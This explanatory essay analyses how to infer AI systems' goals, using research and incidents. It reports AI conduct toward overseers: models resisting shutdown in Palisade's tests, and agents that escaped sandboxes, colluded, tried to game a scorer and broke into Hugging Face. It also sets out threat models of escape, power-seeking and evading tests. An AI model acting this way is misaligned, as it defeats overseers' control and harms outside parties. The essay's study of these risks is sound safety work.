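| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C 70% of the time, each other option 10% | 1.80 | 1.32 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
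| B 70% of the time, each other option 10% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The models in the last two rows are equally erratic, with a variance of 0.48. The one that usually picks B has much higher error-incoherence because it has much less bias. So error-incoherence can rise when a model improves, even if its behaviour is no more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because when the researchers split many answers to the same science question by length, the longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Longer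 reasoning may therefore not cause the incoherence. When a model's reasoning goes wrong, the model may tend both to reason for longer and to answer erratically.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were equally or somewhat less coherent, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course over many steps.

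Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports this only for tasks like those they measured. Each task had a known right answer, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that a badly specified training objective could come to cause most of the errors that more capable models make. A very capable model whose training had rewarded cheating on software tests would then cheat consistently.

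Another problem is that the method measures the consistency of a model's outputs, so a model that pursued one goal in many different ways could look incoherent. A chess player who opens differently in every game still wants to win all of them, and the poacher may vary his route to avoid the rangers.

When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, its answer was different almost every time. An observer looking for a plea to stay connected, or for indifference, could have found either by asking again. This variation is a good reason not to judge a model from a single conversation.

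### Did the models resist being shut down?

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested how models react to being shut down by observing their behaviour. In experiments first reported in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by disabling the script.

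In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions about how to treat a shutdown. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs. Many commentators took this as a sign of an instinct for self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had been instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not told which mattered more. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its main task. When they rewrote the instructions to prioritize allowing the shutdown over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

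Palisade then tested 13 models with many wordings, in more than 100,000 trials. Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance but did not remove it from every model. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message. This is odd, because developers usually train models to give the standing instructions more weight.

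| What the instructions said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs |
| Allow yourself to be shut down | o3 interfered in 7 of 100 early runs; in later tests Grok 4 interfered in up to 97 per cent |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | No interference by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 or o4-mini in the DeepMind tests |
| After a shutdown you will never run again | Models interfered more often |

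The DeepMind result is strong evidence that unclear priorities caused much of the original behaviour. A model with a strong survival goal would not stop resisting just because its instructions became clearer. But finding no resistance does not prove that a model never resists. If a model resists in 1 per cent of runs, a researcher who runs 100 trials has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no resistance.

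The last row of the table is harder to explain by ambiguity. Telling a model that it will never run again does not make its instructions less clear, yet it increased resistance. Perhaps the models put some value on continuing to exist. They were also trained on many stories in which a machine fights to stay switched on, and the warning may have prompted them to continue such a story. One way to test these explanations against each other would be to tell a model that a different program will never run again and see whether it protects that one too.

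Grok 4 resisted shutdown so much more than the other twelve models that it can distort a summary of the results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* interprets most of the findings on those twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims that people often conflate: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will, and that they will do so when the result would be a catastrophe. Palisade's tests directly support the first claim, but a model skipping a shutdown script to finish some arithmetic is much weaker evidence about the other two.

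### Why did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of them got out of their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research then sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and they seem to have been mainly interested in learning how the test was scored.

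To pass, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and submit a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

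The agents did not simply hand the flags in, because they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so as far as METR could tell the agents could have passed at once. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents knew it too, would have found the attack on Hugging Face pointless. As with Khrushchev's missiles, the attack makes sense only in light of a mistaken belief, in this case that the check was running.

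The agents' behavior is the best evidence for METR's reading. They had the flags by 9 July, but most of the messages they exchanged over the next day and a half were about making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and accelerated on 11 July. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to continue. Stealing a worked solution could still have helped an agent whose task was possible, since the scorer might then have accepted its result as legitimate, but many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

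METR also used AI to label the reasons that agents gave in their chains of thought. It examined the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for joining. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
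| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels hardly separate the two explanations, because at least 86 of the agents must have had both top reasons. METR's AI therefore also picked a main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30 per cent. But METR considers the two motives often ambiguous, since an agent might study another's attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it. One of the attack's most important coordinators had written that it might find records of earlier attempts at its own task, and that even failed ones could contain new ideas.

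In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also names learning about the scorer as the most common reason. He drew on the same analysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

The labels have other weaknesses. The investigators relied on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had no time to check its labels in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators looked only at the dates that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says that any removal important to its conclusions was noted.

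The chains of thought are somewhat more trustworthy than a suspect's statement. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. They therefore had less reason to fake it. Written reasoning can still leave out part of what made a model act, and METR found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

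An unclear instruction is a much weaker explanation here than in the shutdown tests. METR searched 10 to 30 transcripts for this and found that agents often acknowledged doing something unintended. It found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that its actions were outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

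Learning about the scorer and stealing answers are both means to a further goal, and the investigation provides less evidence about what that goal was. The obvious candidate is a passing score, which is close to what this sort of training rewards. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One that thought the scorer would reject it anyway reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such agents may have wanted the group to succeed, or they may have been following other agents' instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

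The agents' behaviour also fits the hot-mess theory only in part. They argued, crashed their own systems and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. But hundreds of them kept working towards the same unwanted end, which is hard to describe as an aimless accident.

A developer could narrow down the goal by giving new agents the same impossible tasks, in an environment with no way out, and truthfully telling half of them that nobody will read the record of their actions. Agents that wanted only a passing score should submit the flag and stop. If they kept investigating the scorer, they would have to want something more. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and barred even its own researchers from using it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

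### Lessons from a chimp

The discussion so far applies words such as "wanted" and "believed" to software. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that such language can mislead researchers. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

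In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his apparent sentences repeated signs his teachers had just made.

The comparison fits some evidence about AI better than the rest. One of the OpenAI agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others. The words alone are weak evidence of anything like the excitement a reader naturally imagines, because a language model has learned from people who write like that when they are excited. The first reports on shutdown had the same problem, because a striking behaviour was easy to explain by a human motive. Like Terrace, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for something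 in the situation that could produce the behaviour without that motive.

People often reply to such warnings that harmful behaviour matters whatever its motive. Hugging Face had to expel the intruders whether they wanted answers, information about the scorer or nothing at all. A developer can also limit what its agents can reach without first working out what they want. This is a good argument for acting quickly and for safeguards that work against any goal. But motive still matters, because the cause of a behaviour determines which remedy will stop it. If agents break out to steal answers, a company can keep the answers off the internet. That would do little to stop agents that want to know how they will be judged. After the attack, METR asked companies to investigate the underlying "motives" in serious incidents and how training had produced them.

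Observers can treat a model's goal as a prediction about what it will do when its circumstances change, without deciding whether it has feelings or human-like intentions. For example, someone who thinks o3 disabled the shutdown script to finish its maths problems would expect it to stop doing so once the instructions put the shutdown first, while someone who thinks it was trying to survive would not.

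## What carries over from rival states to AI systems with different values?

Attributing a goal to an AI system can be treated as predicting how its behaviour will change with circumstances. Analysts try to make the same kind of prediction about foreign governments, so the record of governments misjudging rivals may help people avoid similar mistakes about AI, as long as the two cases are alike in the relevant ways.

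### Which mistakes could recur?

Mirror-imaging may well carry over to AI systems. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be much stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of these. An analyst makes the same mistake as the artists by assuming that an AI wants status or freedom because a person in its place would.

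Observers may also rule out an act because it seems to make no sense, as American analysts did with missiles in Cuba. The attack on Hugging Face could have seemed just as pointless. A developer that plans only for misbehaviour with a purpose is relying on its own guess about what that purpose could be.

Odd goals are also easy to confuse with poor reasoning. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The goal sounds stupid, but the AI could be very good at getting ships, money and computers for the job. He also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a man could plan expertly, for instance by booking his painful operations for Tuesdays.

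People may also underestimate an AI because they assume it will never be more than a docile servant. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects many people to think this way and so to feel certain of winning any conflict. Israeli officers made a similar mistake when they thought Hamas could not carry out its invasion plan. Observers could also make the opposite mistake and see a hidden aim in an AI's erratic answers, just as governments tend to see a plan in a rival's confused actions.

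### What can a developer do that a foreign ministry cannot?

Bostrom argues that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist, even though the two people seem very different. The same is true of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Analysts can't rely on this similarity when they study AI, but they gain other advantages.

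| | Foreign government | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Human | Partly learned from human writing, otherwise uncertain |
| Past record | Often decades of disputes | Short, and often from an earlier version |
| Repeating a situation | Almost never possible | Possible thousands of times |
| Altering the actor to see what changes | Not possible | Possible, by retraining it or changing its instructions |
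| Reading its private reasoning | Through spies, or in archives years later | Often possible, though what it writes may be incomplete |

The first row is less bleak than Bostrom's examples suggest. He noted that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from human writing and seem to pick up some human tendencies from it, such as how GPT-4o discounts delayed rewards. This still gives people and models less in common than a shared biology would, because a model can describe fear as people do without fear affecting its choices the way it affects people's choices.

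Being able to repeat a situation is a bigger advantage, but it helps much less if the system recognises a test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Suppose a system recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it misbehaves 2 per cent of the time. A developer who runs 1,000 tests will see misbehaviour about once and may expect about 1,000 cases in a million real uses, when there will be about 20,000. Running more tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. This is misspecification, because the developer has wrongly assumed that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

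Successive versions of a model cause a different problem. A foreign leader may stay in power for twenty years, while a developer may replace a model within months, and retraining can change its goals. Even if its goals stay the same, its behaviour may change. Goldstein points out that models' abilities sometimes jump when developers train them with more data and computing power. One version may stay inside its test environment only because it cannot get out, much as an R that badly wants the province may stay at home until its neighbour sells its missiles. The developer can repeat every test on the new version, which no foreign ministry can do with a new president, but good results from the old version are only weak evidence about the new one.

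### Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent values for its own sake. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would not have to come to want good things, though some people hope it would. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

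The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that reason cannot determine what people should want, but Bostrom argues that it does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs can move people to act, a very intelligent system might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not show that strange goals are likely. Bostrom says people might deliberately build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that values human welfare, though he thinks one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build.

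*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might change what it wants in order to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. Its goals would then depend partly on its intelligence and on how others treated it. Bostrom had already accepted that an agent might adopt new final goals for such reasons. The argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI's goals will stay fixed as it becomes more capable, but it does not show that intelligence leads to any particular goal, including a kind one.

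A more practical objection is based on how today's language models behave. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that we can't assume a more advanced system would understand its instructions so crudely.

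He is right that current models rarely read instructions so literally. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that they were doing something unintended and continued anyway. A model's answer about an imaginary experiment is also weaker evidence than its behaviour when cheating would raise its score.

### Predicting means without knowing ends

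Orthogonality suggests that an AI's intelligence reveals little about its final goals, but an observer may still be able to predict some of its intermediate ones. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors.

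Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals, in such a wide range of situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

- staying in existence;
- keeping its present final goals, since an agent whose goals changed would stop working towards the old ones;
- becoming more intelligent and better informed;
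- getting better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Mearsheimer puts a state's survival first for much the same reason, and the exceptions are similar. Some rulers put something sacred above survival, and a software agent might have no reason to avoid deletion if a copy with the same goals carried on.

A modest goal does not necessarily limit how many resources an agent will take. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if using more resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

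Bostrom does not claim that convergence makes an agent's specific actions easy to predict. An observer may correctly expect a superintelligence to seek resources and still have no idea how it will get them. In the State R example, an observer could similarly know that R wanted to be stronger without knowing whether it would build a harbour, sign an alliance or invade.

### How far do such predictions go?

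Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined power roughly as the ability to achieve many different goals, and showed that keeping more options open is best for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four.

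Thorstad objects that counting value assignments reveals little about which values an AI will have. A person could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of assigning values to these acts would make the person prefer a crime. This does not make most people criminals, because upbringing does not assign values at random, and neither does AI training.

He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and staying on still leads to two states. If all rankings of the twelve are equally likely, the best state is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so by the same counting argument most AI systems would go there. A sensible reply is that an AI would probably see the ten states as much the same. That reply implies that the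 number of options matters only if the AI cares about the differences between them, which depends on its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an observer could predict about an AI that maximises expected utility without any idea which outcomes it prefers. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one course of action offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. But in practice most courses of action open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then always predict the choice.

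In a small version of his example, an AI faces three possible outcomes. It can have either the power to rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, or the power to raise one outcome's chance to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An easy-to-please AI values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, while a hard-to-please AI values one at 1 and the other two at 0. The table shows each AI's expected utility.

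| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first AI wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. They therefore prefer different powers, and an observer who knows only that an AI seeks power cannot tell which power it will choose.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful when an AI has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, since that would help with nearly any goal. But the AI's present prospects also matter. Suppose a bid for control has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the AI values success at 1 and failure at 0. An AI that values its present prospects at 0.1 should make the attempt, but one that values them at 0.9 should not.

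Thorstad's main objection is that AI systems could find power useful without pursuing it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe requires many systems to go that far. As a comparison, Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving an AI fewer agents to interact with.

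These objections seriously weaken any claim that catastrophe follows from the logic of goals alone, but they do not show that catastrophe is unlikely. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he leaves open how hard it will be to give such agents good goals. Convergence is most useful to an observer as a list of things to watch for. When o3 interfered with its shutdown, for example, it may have done so only to finish its maths problems.

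### Could people and AI systems strike a bargain?

An AI that wanted something people would not give it could still settle with them. Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to future AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's, and which reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. War would destroy some of what both sides want, so both should prefer some settlement to fighting.

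Goldstein gives three reasons why they might fail to agree.

**People and an AI may disagree about who would win a war between them.** People have no past wars against AI to learn from, and they can't work out the chance of victory from an AI's test scores. The AI may also analyse the evidence very differently.

**Power may shift too quickly.** Suppose humanity and an AI dispute resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war in either year would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. The winner of a war this year keeps what is left of both years' resources. Humanity has a 90 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent next year, so war now is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to humanity. If the AI gave up everything this year, humanity would get 1. But the AI could still fight next year for an expected 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so humanity could not count on more than 0.28 then. Humanity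 attacks because the total of 1.28 is less than it expects from war now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humanity 1.7 over the two years and the AI 0.3, but humanity could not trust the AI to keep it once the AI was stronger. If humanity's chance fell only to 60 per cent, it could fight next year for an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Peace could then be worth at least 1.48 to humanity, and a deal would be possible.

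**Humans and AIs may be unable to limit a war once it starts.** Human enemies can sometimes tacitly agree to spare each other's cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so there may be no obvious restraint for both sides to copy. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that holds back alone gets 0, and its enemy gets 0.3. So holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

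Power shifts are the most distinctive of these problems, because some of the things an AI might bargain over would change the balance of power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also suggests deliberately creating similarities, perhaps by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

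The Effective Altruism Forum post *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic, arguing from examples in nature that power-seeking agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. But animal species have often had a long time to adapt to one another and rarely gain a large advantage within a year, so they are a poor guide to the case that worries Goldstein most.

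### What would better knowledge of an AI's preferences change?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines conflict involving artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or greater. It mostly discusses conflict between AGIs, but much of the reasoning also applies when one side is human.

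Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers what would happen if an AGI could prove what it wants. In the earlier bargaining example, B's cost of war was either 0.3 or 0.05, and A could not tell which. If B could let A inspect its utility function, a B with a cost of 0.05 would do so, and A would demand only 0.55. If B refused, A would infer that B's cost was 0.3 and could safely demand 0.8. Neither type of B would fight.

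Better knowledge would not solve the other problems. An AGI that can prove what it wants today may still be unable to credibly promise what it will do once it is stronger. Two AGIs that understand each other perfectly could still make incompatible commitments. Each might bind itself to accept no less than 60 per cent of a prize before learning that the other had done the same. Clifton also warns that a partial improvement could make matters worse, because an AGI whose commitments are more credible may make more threats and carry out more of them.

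Knowing an AGI's preferences might also show that there are few deals both sides would accept. A spiteful AGI would count its opponent's losses as gains, so war would seem less bad to it and it would accept fewer settlements. Clifton suggests that training could produce such preferences if it rewarded agents for outscoring rivals, since harming a rival can work as well as doing better oneself. A developer who discovered that training had this effect could change it before there was an AGI to bargain with.

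### Can a developer make a deal with an AI?

Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they could gain from trade and would lose by fighting. The obvious objection is that to make a deal with an AI system, people must be able to know what it wants and trust its promises.

Suppose a system estimates that it has a 10 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control if it tries. Escape would be worth 100 to it, and a failed attempt would leave it 5 worse off, so trying is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. The developer promises it something worth 8 if it does not try. If the system thinks the developer is 90 per cent likely to keep the promise, the offer is worth 7.2 and it accepts. At 60 per cent, the offer is worth only 4.8 and it tries to escape. The developer and the system therefore have to trust each other, and rights that a court would enforce might make the developer's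 promise more credible.

The developer must also offer something the system wants. Witkoff offered Iran free fuel that it did not want, and a developer might similarly offer computing time to a system that cares only about its score on a test. If an offer fails, the developer may not know whether the system wants something else or does not trust the promise.

Bostrom describes how an AI could make its promises credible by adopting a final goal of keeping them and letting others verify that it has this goal. But verification requires the ability to read an AI's goals, which the developer lacks. Without such a goal, an AI may keep a promise only while it benefits from doing so. If the system's chance of escape rose to 20 per cent, trying to escape would be worth 20 − 4 = 16, and an offer worth 8 would no longer be enough. A new version might not consider itself bound by the old version's promise.

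Small deals may still be worth trying, especially those in which the AI does its part first and the developer can check the result. They are least reliable with a capable system whose goals nobody understands, which is also the case where the developer most needs them.

### Finding out the goal or doing without it

A developer who does not know what a system wants can try to find out or choose safeguards that work for many possible utility functions. State R shows why the difference matters. Suppose R's neighbour assumes that R wants a harbour worth 40. The neighbour threatens a trade ban if an attack fails, and thinks the ban would bring R's loss in a failed attack to 60. But R's own utility function determines how bad the ban is, just as it determines how good the province is. In the table, R's chance of success is 0.3 at first and 0.05 after the neighbour strengthens its defences.

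| What R is really like | Success | Failure | Value of attacking at 0.3 | Value of attacking at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 40 | −60 | −30 | −55 |
| Sees the province as the nation's birthplace | 200 | −60 | +18 | −47 |
| Hardly cares about trade | 40 | −10 | +5 | −7.5 |
| Has rulers who would welcome a foreign enemy to blame | 40 | +10 | +19 | +11.5 |

The trade ban deters only the version of R that the neighbour designed it for. It even encourages the version in the last row to attack, because the rulers can use the ban to rally their public. The stronger defences deter every version except this last one, which still attacks but does less harm on average. If a successful attack would do the neighbour 100 units of harm, the average falls from 30 units to 5.

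Threatening to shut down a misbehaving AI has the same weakness as the trade ban. It may deter a system that needs to keep running, but it won't deter one that has already finished its task or expects a copy to carry on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that if developers penalise power-seeking only where they see it, training may reward systems for seeking power discreetly. Restricting a system's access to networks, money and other machines is more like strengthening the border, because it limits the damage the system can do, whatever it wants.

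A safeguard that works whatever a system's goals are may still fail against a more capable system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had first escaped from environments meant to contain them. Restrictions also make a harmless system less useful, just as training an image classifier to resist every opponent made it less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Knowing a system's goal would let a developer remove unnecessary restrictions, but only if the test of that goal is good enough. Suppose 5 per cent of systems have dangerous goals. A harmless system is worth 50 units without restrictions and 30 with them. A dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm without restrictions and 50 with them. With no test, the average result is −2.5 if the developer leaves every system unrestricted and +26 if it restricts them all. A perfect test would raise the average to +47.5, because the developer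 could discard the dangerous systems and leave the rest unrestricted.

If dangerous systems recognise the test and pass it half the time, however, lifting the restrictions on every system that passes yields only 47.5 − 25 = 22.5, while keeping them in place yields 27.25. With these numbers, the developer should lift the restrictions only if fewer than 40 per cent of dangerous systems would pass. Until it has good evidence that the share is that low, it should reject systems that fail the test and keep the restrictions on those that pass.
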